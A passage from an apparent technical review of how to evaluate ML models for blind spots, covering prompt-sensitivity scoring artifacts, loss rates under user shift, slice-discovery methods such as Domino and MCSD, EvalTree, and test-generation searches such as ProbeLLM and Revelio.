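CLIP met its 90% coverage target on the cars overall, as expected in theory, but for one model of car the set contained the right label only 18% of the time. The problem was much smaller for the two models that recognise cars better, and almost absent on Food-101. A large difference in difficulty between classes is therefore enough to produce the gap, and a shift can create such a difference. These tests measured only coverage, so they don't show how much harm a missed class would do in practice.

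### Prompt sensitivity as a scoring artifact

Many studies report that small changes in a prompt's wording cause large changes in a language model's accuracy. This would be a serious weakness in zero-shot use, where the user has no labelled data for choosing a good wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the effect comes from how evaluators score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark.

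The largest difference came from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2 (9B), an open-weight model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. In this method, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. When Gemma-2 instead wrote out its answers, and another language model judged whether they matched the reference, the standard deviation fell to 0.005 around an average accuracy of 90.3%.

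Log-likelihood scoring gave a capable model 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. One likely reason is that some templates ask for a full sentence, such as "The answer is" followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction is likely to write "The" next, so the probabilities of the bare options may be poor evidence of which one it would choose.

Scoring free-form answers has a similar problem. A standard score for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years".

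The scoring rule also affects how models rank. The second and third columns below show how well the rankings under different templates agree with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the first three rows, these two columns cover only the four open-weight models. The last column comes from a separate study in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

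| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, automatic scoring | Ranking agreement, model as judge | Questions with all 12 answers right or all 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
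| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, automatic scoring was as stable as scoring by a judge, because the program accepted different ways of writing the same expression. So the problem is crude scoring rules, not automatic scoring in general. On GPQA, the ranking still changed a good deal even when a judge scored the answers.

Overall, people found all 12 answers equally right or equally wrong on 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have little effect. But on the other 27%, the model was right with some wordings and wrong with others. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling did not cause these changes. On MATH, each template also came with different solved examples, which may explain some of the changes.

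Average accuracy can stay almost the same across templates while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 140 of them the model is right under half of the templates, independently of the other questions. The number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about six questions, which is 0.6 percentage points. This is close to the standard deviation Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where 14% of the questions in the human study had mixed results.

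*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing usually changed a model's average accuracy by no more than 5%, and never by more than 7.3%, even though the answers to many individual questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Stronger models and those with reasoning turned on were more stable on two mathematics benchmarks. Even when average accuracy is stable, whether a user gets the right answer can depend on how they word the question.

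A judge model's verdict can also depend on how its prompt is worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which compared two judging prompts with the same meaning, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking one against a reference. When checking answers against a reference, the judge used by Hua and colleagues agreed closely with people (a Cohen's κ of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), though less so on NarrativeQA (0.67).

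Nobody has found a wording that reliably makes judges consistent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts. Different judge models agreed more often when the prompt demanded a strict output format, but the effect was no longer significant after controlling for other features of the wording. Evaluators should therefore publish the exact judging prompt and the judge's name.

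### A loss rate is not a fall in accuracy

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)" when the users of a language model change. The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost to a rival trained on the new users' data, but a reader could easily take it to mean that accuracy fell by 73%.

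The LENS framework uses WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers divided the English prompts by time, type of user and region. For one comparison, they fine-tuned one copy of a small language model on prompts and answers from Tokyo and another copy, the oracle, on the same amount of data from California. Both copies then answered 100 new prompts from California, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which the oracle won.

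The table gives averages over 192 such settings and three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. MAUVE, which measures how similar two sets of prompts are, averaged 0.96 for random samples of the whole collection.

| What changed | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

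Two equally good models would each win as often as they lose, so a loss rate should be compared with the win rate, not with zero. On that basis, a delay in the training data had a modest effect on average, with the models trained on delayed data losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%. The effect grew with longer delays. In one case, a model trained on the first months of data and tested about four months later lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%.

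For new types of user and new regions, the oracle won almost every time, but the loss rate doesn't measure by how much. If the oracle's answers were slightly better on 88 of 100 prompts, the loss rate would be 88% even if both models' answers were all good enough for the users.

It is also unclear why these two rates are so high. Prompts differed less between types of user than between time periods by the MAUVE measure, yet the loss rate was twice as high for types of user. The design may explain part of this. The two models had similar training data in the time comparisons, because the oracle's data covered the earlier months as well as the new one, but they had data from entirely different users or regions in the other comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users often send the same template repeatedly, so an oracle may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

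A simple control would be to compare two models trained on separate random samples of all the prompts. They should win equally often, and if they did not, something other than the shift would be affecting the results. The paper has such a baseline for its similarity measures but not for its loss rates. The results are a good reason to test a narrowly fine-tuned model on each new group of users. However, they don't show how many more wrong answers those users would get, and they may not apply to general assistants with much broader training.

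### Reporting results for each group

Reporting results for each group separately fixes a misleading average, but it requires enough labelled examples in every group. If a model's true accuracy on night photographs is 40%, a random sample of 100 of them will usually give an estimate within ten points of that, while a sample of ten could be off by 30.

Some groups will also look bad by luck. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of 1,000 classes. With ten test pictures per class, about 70 classes will score 70% or less. With 50 pictures per class, usually none will. An evaluator should report the number of examples behind each score, and compare the worst score with a simulated noise floor, as Sharma and Dutta did.

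| Measure | What it can conceal | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on shifted data | Groups with a much higher error rate | Accuracy and number of examples for each group |
| Correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift | Subsets on which better models do worse | Correlations on subsets, checked with new models and new examples, and the difference in accuracy |
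| Average conformal coverage | Classes whose sets rarely contain the right label | Coverage of each class on labelled data from the new setting, the noise floor and the average set size |
| Standard deviation of accuracy across prompts | Correct answers scored as wrong, and single answers that change with the wording | The scoring rule, the share of questions with mixed results, and a sample graded by people |
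| Score from a judge model | Dependence on the judge and its prompt | The judge's name, its exact prompt and its agreement with people |
| Loss rate against an adapted model | How much worse the answers are, and whether they are still acceptable | Win and tie rates, a control with random samples, and the share of acceptable answers |

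## Finding blind spots by grouping the errors on a labelled test set

An evaluator must define groups before reporting accuracy for each one. Slice discovery is meant for test sets that lack the metadata to define them, such as the time each photograph was taken. A program sorts labelled examples into groups of similar ones and picks out the groups with many errors. A person or another model then works out what the examples in each of these groups have in common.

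### Inputs and outputs

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem formally. A method takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples, and most methods also use an embedding of each example. The examples should not come from the classifier's training data, because large networks classify nearly all of that data correctly. The method returns a set of slicing functions ψ₁ to ψ_k, each of which indicates whether an example belongs to its group.

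In their tests, a slice S counts as weak if accuracy there is more than ten points lower than elsewhere. A method succeeds if, for every such slice, it returns at least one group ψ that consists mostly of examples from the slice:

P(x is in S | ψ(x, y) = 1) > β

Here β is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. The group doesn't have to contain much of the slice. If a test set has 300 night photographs, a group made up of ten of them meets the condition.

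### How Domino works

Domino has three steps:

1. **Embed.** CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into an embedding. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues used similar encoders trained on medical reports.
2. **Group.** A mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups, sorts the examples by embedding, true label and predicted label.
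3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then looks for the closest match among the text embeddings of thousands of phrases. For a group of cats at night, the subtraction removes what all cats share and should leave something close to "night".

In the second step, each group j has a typical embedding μ_j with a spread Σ_j, and its own frequencies of true labels y and predictions ŷ. The probability that an example with embedding z belongs to group j is

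P(j | z, y, ŷ) ∝ P(j) · N(z; μ_j, Σ_j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

where N is the normal density. The program alternates between computing these probabilities and updating the groups until they fit the data well. A higher γ gives more weight to the labels and predictions, so the examples in a group share a type of error but may look less alike.

Suppose cats by day and cats at night are two equally common groups, and the classifier has labelled a dim picture of a cat "dog". The picture's embedding fits the day group 1.5 times as well as the night group, but the classifier predicts "dog" for only 5% of the day group and for 60% of the night group. With γ = 0, the odds are 1.5 to 1 that the picture belongs to the day group. With γ = 1, they are 8 to 1 that it belongs to the night group.

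On natural images, the phrase Domino ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of slice. The right name was among its top ten phrases in 49% to 57% of slices.

### Other ways to form the groups

Spotlight, an earlier method, searches the embedding space for dense regions where the classifier's loss is high. PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, compresses the classifier's embeddings to two dimensions and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then groups the examples with a mixture model and ranks the groups by their error rate times their number of errors. The compression helps because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions.

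These methods have no direct measure of coherence. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose one that needs no labels for the slices. They link each example to its k nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, and set q_ij to 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i, and to 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a group S is

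MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ q_ij, summed over all pairs in S

This is the average number of an example's nearest neighbours that are also in the group. If k is 10 and six of each member's neighbours are in the group, the compactness is 6. Their method, MCSD, gives each example a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ_i w_i · loss_i + λ · Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij

The weights must add up to at most a chosen share of the dataset, and λ sets how much coherence matters. The examples with the highest weights form the group.

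MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to a model that detects pedestrians in driving scenes. The model's average precision, a standard score for detection, was 71.4% overall and 53.8% on the group that MCSD found. All the pictures they sampled from that group were taken at night.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by the model's own intermediate predictions. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Using only the misclassified pictures, CB-SLICE finds the concepts whose values most affect the predicted class, then clusters the pictures by the model's scores for those concepts. It explains each group by listing the concepts that most determine which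 pictures belong to it.

In one group of errors from the Waterbirds dataset, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in that dataset are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain the mistakes. The method requires training a concept bottleneck model with a suitable list of concepts, so it can't be applied directly to CLIP or a commercial model.

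### Tests with planted blind spots

Nobody has a full list of a real model's blind spots, so researchers plant some and count how many a method finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, with three types of slice:

- **Rare:** a subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlation:** the class usually occurs together with something else, such as a collapsed lung with a chest drain.
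- **Noisy label:** between 1% and 30% of the slice's training labels are wrong.

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But on correlation slices in natural images, simply grouping the images by true and predicted class worked better than Domino's mixture model.

A method that misses a planted slice may have found a real weakness instead. Plumb and colleagues created SpotCheck to avoid this problem, using artificial pictures of coloured shapes. They trained classifiers to detect whether a picture contains a square, and mislabelled all training pictures with certain combinations of features. The classifiers then had almost zero accuracy on those combinations and about 99% on everything else, so the researchers knew every blind spot. They ran a similar test on COCO photographs, but could not rule out other weaknesses there.

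Yu and colleagues compared methods on dcbench, a public collection of 886 settings with the same three types of slice. In the table, the SpotCheck and COCO columns give the share of planted blind spots that a method's groups covered. The dcbench columns give the average share of a group's top ten pictures that belong to the planted slice.

| Method | SpotCheck | COCO | dcbench, rare | dcbench, correlation | dcbench, noisy label |
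|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | not tested | not tested | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot ranked first in its developers' tests but last on dcbench, in a comparison run by the developers of MCSD, which ranked first. The tests differ in how blind spots are planted and how success is defined, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to a new problem. A more informative result is that every method found far fewer blind spots in COCO's photographs than in SpotCheck's pictures of shapes, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed the criteria for success on COCO.

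They also found that the methods did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because a method merged two of them into one group. Most methods also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as all zebras. Real models probably have many blind spots, some of them narrow, so tests that plant a single broad one are likely to overestimate how well the methods work.

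Yu and colleagues point out that manifold compactness ranks the four methods on dcbench in nearly the same order as the planted slices do. This is weak support for using it as a general measure of coherence, because there are only four methods and MCSD maximises compactness directly.

CB-SLICE did better than the other methods in most of its developers' tests. On Waterbirds, with one way of training the concept bottleneck model, 83% of its top ten pictures came from the right slice, compared with 62% for Domino. But the list of concepts already included the background, the property that defines the hidden slices. Someone who doesn't suspect the background might leave it off the list.

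Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 53% to 72%. Konforti and colleagues replaced the usual validation set with one drawn from the training data, where birds on unusual backgrounds are rare, which may explain part of the difference.

### When the tested model supplies the embedding

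PlaneSpot and Spotlight normally use the classifier's own embeddings. This may be circular, because if the classifier can't distinguish two kinds of input, their embeddings will be mixed together and no clustering method will separate them.

The classifier in the earlier example is 40% accurate on the 300 night photographs. Suppose its embeddings group them with 900 daytime photographs on which it is 97% accurate. The classifier is about 83% accurate on the combined group, and only a quarter of the group is night photographs, so a reviewer may overlook it. Grouping by predictions as well as embeddings would help, because 180 of the 207 errors in the group are on night photographs.

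The evidence on grouping errors by the classifier's own embeddings is mixed. Eyuboglu and colleagues changed only the embedding in Domino's framework. With the classifier's own embeddings, the share of the top ten pictures that belonged to the target slice was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with embeddings from CLIP or from BiT, a separate network trained on images alone. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its embeddings can separate X-rays with drains from those without.

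By contrast, Plumb and colleagues report that the two methods using the classifier's own embeddings found the most blind spots on SpotCheck, and that their success depended less on which features defined the blind spot. On COCO, PlaneSpot still came first, but Domino overtook Spotlight. Plumb and colleagues attribute this partly to CLIP's embeddings, which probably suit photographs better than artificial shapes.

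So a classifier's own embeddings often, but not always, contain enough information to find its blind spots. Both studies tested classifiers trained for a particular task, so neither measured how well this works for zero-shot CLIP, where Domino would be using the tested model's own embeddings. A sensible precaution is to repeat the search with embeddings from a differently trained network, such as BiT, and compare the groups.

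### Grouping test questions by the capability they need

For language models, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, avoid the tested model's embeddings altogether. They group benchmark questions by the capability that each one requires:

1. A language model reads each question and describes the capability it needs, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. A separate model turns these descriptions into embeddings.
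3. A clustering program splits the questions into groups, splits each group again, and continues down to single questions. The result is a tree.
4. Working upwards from the single questions, a language model summarises the capabilities below each node, or branching point, in one description.

EvalTree then compares the tested model's accuracy at each node with a threshold τ that the user chooses. It uses a binomial test, which gives the probability of so few correct answers if the true accuracy were τ. Suppose τ is 70% and the model answers 22 of 40 questions correctly (55%). The probability of 22 or fewer correct answers is about 3%, so the result is significant at the usual 5% level. If the model answered 11 of 20 questions correctly, its accuracy would be the same but the probability would be 11%, so the node would not count as weak.

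A weak node appears in the final list only if all its sufficiently large children are weak too. Otherwise the program moves down the tree. For example, if a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic operations, the real weakness may be abstract algebra. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% accurate at analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

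EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of tests. If a model's true accuracy were exactly τ everywhere, up to about five of every 100 nodes would look weak by chance at the 5% level, although the rule about children removes some of these. Zeng and colleagues leave it to users to account for this when choosing τ. They also checked the weak nodes on questions not used to build the tree, and accuracy there was generally below τ too.

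The EvalTree paper compared its method with two others. TextDiff gives a language model samples of failed and successful questions and asks how they differ. QualEval has a language model draw up a single list of, say, 20 capabilities and assigns each question to some of them. On MATH and on 10,000 WildChat conversations, the tested model's accuracy was lower on the weaknesses EvalTree found than on those found by either other method. The paper also used made-up results for a hypothetical model with ten planted weaknesses on each benchmark. EvalTree usually matched the planted weaknesses better than the other methods did at their best.

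EvalTree was also cheaper. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much in language model use with TextDiff, and about eight times as much with QualEval. When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on new practice problems generated from EvalTree's list of weaknesses, its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as with problems generated from a general description of the benchmark.

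A low score at a node may reflect how the answers were scored rather than a weakness in the model. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at a node about ethical and inclusive communication. Many requests at that node were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to models that refused.

Grouping errors by capability can also scatter a single failure mode, such as overlooking the word "not", across many nodes, and none of them may stand out. ProbeLLM groups errors by mechanism, which is meant to avoid this.

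### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Finding a group of errors is useful only if someone can work out what the group represents. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested whether 15 computer science students could do this. The researchers trained a small image model to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any errors. They collected 20 groups from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot and 20 sets of randomly chosen mistakes.

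Each student saw 12 of these, with up to 20 pictures in each, and described where the model seemed to underperform. This produced 180 hypotheses, such as "broccoli on pizza". To check them, the researchers used CLIP to search for pictures that matched each description and confirmed the matches by hand. They found enough pictures for 136 of the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 points below its accuracy on a sample of pictures of the same object.

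| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that matched the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino had a statistically significant advantage over random mistakes. More than a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino's groups were still wrong, as were about half of those based on PlaneSpot's.

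Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Three students described each group. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, and each gave a different one for 30%.

Coherence is a poor guide because a method can pick out the pictures of one kind that the model got wrong and leave out those it got right, as in Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a group shows only zebras with people although the model is weak on all zebras. A developer might then collect the wrong kind of pictures.

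### Checking the complete slice

The remedy is to find every test example that fits the description, including those the model got right, and measure accuracy on all of them. Keyword searches miss many of these examples. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location, and searching for a longer list of phrases that a researcher wrote found 65%.

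*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model instead. Its tool, SemSlicer, turns a description such as "Muslim" into a yes/no question, which the language model answers for every text in the dataset. Yang and colleagues call this semantic slicing. In the best fully automatic version, GPT-4 Turbo labels eight examples, and a smaller, cheaper model uses these to label the rest. Labelling 6,000 online comments for one description cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers.

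The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members. Its F1 score, which combines the share of selected texts that belong to the slice with the share of the slice that was selected, averaged 72% but was only 30% on comments that mention men. However, the researchers also inspected 40 texts that SemSlicer had apparently included by mistake in four low-scoring slices. They judged that 24 of these did belong and that the human labellers had missed them.

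The tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 true slices. SemSlicer's imperfect versions of the slices revealed all seven, with one false alarm. Wrongly included examples usually pull the measured accuracy towards the average without hiding a large gap. If a fifth of the pictures labelled "night" were daytime ones, the classifier in the earlier example would appear 51% accurate at night instead of 40%, which is still far below 95%.

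Small slices remain a problem. A sentiment model was right on 50% of the hotel reviews about the pool, but there were only about 12 of them, so the difference was not significant. A slice's description may also need revision. One researcher used SemSlicer to find texts about gender, then realised after reading them that the real interest was imbalances of power.

GH-ESD, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Apple, finds and checks possible blind spots in object-detection models. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", drawing on both general knowledge and descriptions of the pictures. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors showed no consistent trend.

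On 21 types of detection error defined by experts, an average of 73% of the top ten examples were correct, compared with 63% for the best competing method. The test was easier than real use because the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions outside the defined slices with the right answers, whereas a real test set also contains scattered errors that belong to no slice.

Checking a description against a labelled test set works only if the set contains enough matching examples. If a test set has no night photographs, for example, none of these methods can show that a model fails on such photographs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that are rare in the data.

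## Finding blind spots by generating new tests

A fixed test set cannot show failures on inputs it lacks, and the people who build it rarely foresee them all. Lee and Kahng (*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, 2026) interviewed five practitioners who build applications such as banking chatbots on language models. The practitioners' test sets were often informal lists, and unexpected cases kept turning up once people used a product. A fixed set also becomes less useful over time, because newer models solve most of it and make their remaining mistakes on other inputs.

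The alternative is to have a program write new tests and steer it towards inputs the model gets wrong. Unlike slice discovery and EvalTree, this program can produce inputs that no test set includes, but it must produce a correct answer for each one.

### How ProbeLLM searches

ProbeLLM, the tool that Huang and colleagues built for language models, starts from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong. It then repeats five steps:

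1. **Choose broad or local search.** Broad search looks for new topics. Local search stays close to a question it already has.
2. **Choose a question to build on.** A selection rule, explained below, picks it.
3. **Write a new question.** For broad search, the program clusters the questions so far and shows a generator model one typical question from each cluster. The generator then writes one on a different topic. For local search, it changes details of the chosen question, such as a name or a property.
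4. **Work out the answer.** The generator can search the web and run Python code to find or check the reference answer.
5. **Test the model.** A judge model compares the tested model's answer with the reference.

The selection rule has to balance questions that have led to many failures against questions that the search has hardly tried. For a question v that the program derived from an earlier question u, the score is

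score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β · √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N is the number of new tests the search has built on a question, and E is the number of those the model failed. The first term is the observed failure rate. The second term is larger for questions with fewer tests, and β sets its weight. Suppose N(u) is 50, and the model has failed 12 of the 20 tests built on question A and two of the four built on question B. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.49 = 0.99, so the search builds on B next, despite its lower failure rate. With β = 0.1, the search would choose A.

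In the main tests, GPT-5.2 wrote 100 questions for each of five benchmarks, at less than $0.10 per question. To group the failures, ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe how each answer went wrong. An embedding model then encodes the question and description together, so the groups reflect both the topic and the kind of mistake. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups failures that fall in dense regions and leaves isolated ones ungrouped.

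Finally, a language model describes what the failures in each cluster have in common. Its prompt contains typical failures and failures from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. If the tested model fails on "Which of these is not a mammal?" but succeeds on "Which of these is a mammal?", the contrast suggests a problem with negation rather than with animals.

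### What the clusters represent

Huang and colleagues compared the clusters from ProbeLLM's failures with those from failures on existing benchmarks:

| Tested model | Benchmark clusters | Average size | ProbeLLM clusters | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

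For DeepSeek-v3.2, the benchmark clusters contain about 121 failures and ProbeLLM's clusters about 108. For Llama, the totals are 241 and 239. So for these two models, ProbeLLM found no more clustered failures than the benchmarks did, but its failures fell into more and smaller clusters. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of finer and more varied failure modes. The local search may explain part of the difference, because it generates several variations of one question and so tends to produce small, tight clusters.

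The ProbeLLM paper also pooled equal numbers of failures from its generated questions and from the benchmarks, then clustered them again. Few clusters contained failures from both, which suggests that ProbeLLM finds weaknesses the benchmarks miss. But the failures could also have separated because the generated questions differ in style from the benchmark questions.

Many failures belong to no cluster. The share ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 148 of its 293 failures). Two older methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, left 61% and 77% of Llama's failures unclustered, compared with 37% for ProbeLLM. Huang and colleagues call this share the noise rate and treat a high one as a sign of spurious discoveries. But HDBSCAN labels a failure as noise because it has too few close neighbours, so the failure may be an isolated mistake, a flawed question, or the first example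 of a real failure mode that the search has not yet explored.

A simple way to find out is to write several variations of each unclustered failure and see whether the model fails again. Lee and Kahng's tool does something similar for developers. When a user marks an output as wrong and explains why, the tool generates a small set of similar cases for the user to label.

The number of clusters is not a count of the model's failure modes, because it can change with the model that writes the questions. GPT-5.2 had five clusters in a comparison of OpenAI models, but ten when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 wrote the questions. The clustering program's settings also affect which failures are grouped together. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model.

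### Error rates in a search and in use

DeepSeek-v3.2 failed 36% to 46% of the questions that GPT-5.2 wrote, depending on the benchmark the search started from. Its users should not expect it to be wrong that often, because the search chose questions that resembled earlier failures. If a model fails on a share e_i of the inputs of kind i, then

error in use = Σ_i p_i · e_i
error in search = Σ_i q_i · e_i

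where p_i is how often users send inputs of kind i and q_i is how often the search generates them. Suppose a model fails on 50% of questions with a double negative and 4% of all others. Double negatives make up 2% of users' questions, but the search soon spends 80% of its tests on them:

| | Share with double negatives | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users' questions | 2% | 4.9% |
| Search questions | 80% | 40.8% |

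The model is the same in both rows. Nobody can calculate the 4.9% from the 40.8% alone, because the 4.9% depends on p_i, which the search does not measure. The search could also give a figure that is too low, if users often send a kind of input that the generator never writes.

Changing the generator shows how loosely a search error rate is tied to the tested model. These are error rates in searches that started from MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks:

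| Tested model | GPT-5.2 writes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes | Llama 3.3 70B writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46% | 35% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 20% | 71% |

Gemini did worse than DeepSeek on questions written by GPT-5.2 but much better on those written by Claude. Huang and colleagues conclude that stronger generators expose more severe failures, but questions from Llama 3.3, the oldest of the three generators, produced the highest error rates. Llama 3.3 may have written more questions with wrong reference answers.

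Comparisons between tested models also need care, because the search adapts to each model and so each answers different questions. Still, the drop in error rate from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2 is too large to dismiss.

### Combinations of conditions

For models that take images and text, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, search through combinations of conditions. (VLM stands for vision-language model.) Their tool, Revelio, needs a list of concepts written by people. The list for driving has 30, including a cyclist ahead, a green light, fog, and debris 15 to 25 metres away. They define a failure mode as a set of concepts C that occur together and for which

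P(wrong answer | the picture contains every concept in C) ≥ 0.6

This identifies a kind of input, as a blind spot does, but not why the model fails on it. Thirty concepts form about a billion sets, though many are impossible, such as heavy rain with a clear sky. Revelio was limited to 1,000 pictures per model, enough to test 200 sets with five pictures each. It chooses those sets in one of two ways.

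Beam search begins with single concepts, keeps the five most promising and adds another concept to each, for up to five rounds. To avoid keeping five near-copies, it ranks each set by

failure rate − λ · (largest overlap with a set already kept)

The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the total number of distinct concepts in the two sets. For example, {cyclist, fog} and {cyclist, rain} share one of three distinct concepts, so their overlap is 1/3. This strategy assumes that bad combinations contain smaller bad ones, so it can miss concepts that cause trouble only together.

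Thompson sampling spends half the budget on beam search, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the failure rate of every untested set and how uncertain each prediction is. The program draws one random version of all the failure rates that fits these predictions, tests the set with the highest rate in that version, and updates the model. Sets with very uncertain predictions sometimes draw a high rate, so the search keeps trying unfamiliar combinations.

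In the driving test, the CARLA simulator rendered the scenes, and the model had to choose between an emergency stop, slowing down, and continuing at 15 miles per hour. For Gemini 3 Flash with a medium amount of reasoning, failure modes made up 1.5% of randomly chosen sets, 6.5% of sets from beam search and 10.5% of sets from Thompson sampling. Some mistakes were dangerous, such as when Qwen3-VL mistook a dumpster in the lane for one on the sidewalk and drove on at a green light. Others were too cautious, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's emergency stop for a distant barrier in fog.

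For the indoor robot, an image generator produced images of kitchens with and without hazards, and the model being tested had to judge whether a child was at risk. Gemini missed a pair of open scissors, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported a shock risk from an outlet that had a safety cover.

Chaudhary and colleagues added true-or-false statements about each concept to the prompt to test whether the models had detected the objects. Gemini correctly identified a nearby obstruction 98% of the time, yet it chose the wrong action in 27% of the scenes that contained one. It recognised that the car was approaching an intersection only 21% of the time. The trouble with obstructions therefore seems to be in how the model chooses an action, while the trouble with intersections seems to be in perception. However, a statement about an obstruction may itself draw the model's attention to it.

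The failures also carried over to other models. On the ten Thompson-sampled driving sets where Gemini did worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 76% of the time, compared with 17% on random sets. The models may share a blind spot, but wrong reference answers would also make every model appear to fail.

### Pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

An older approach needs neither reference answers nor a list of concepts to get started. If two inputs mean different things and a model treats them as the same, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used this idea to search for failures of CLIP's text encoder. Their system, MultiMon, works in three steps:

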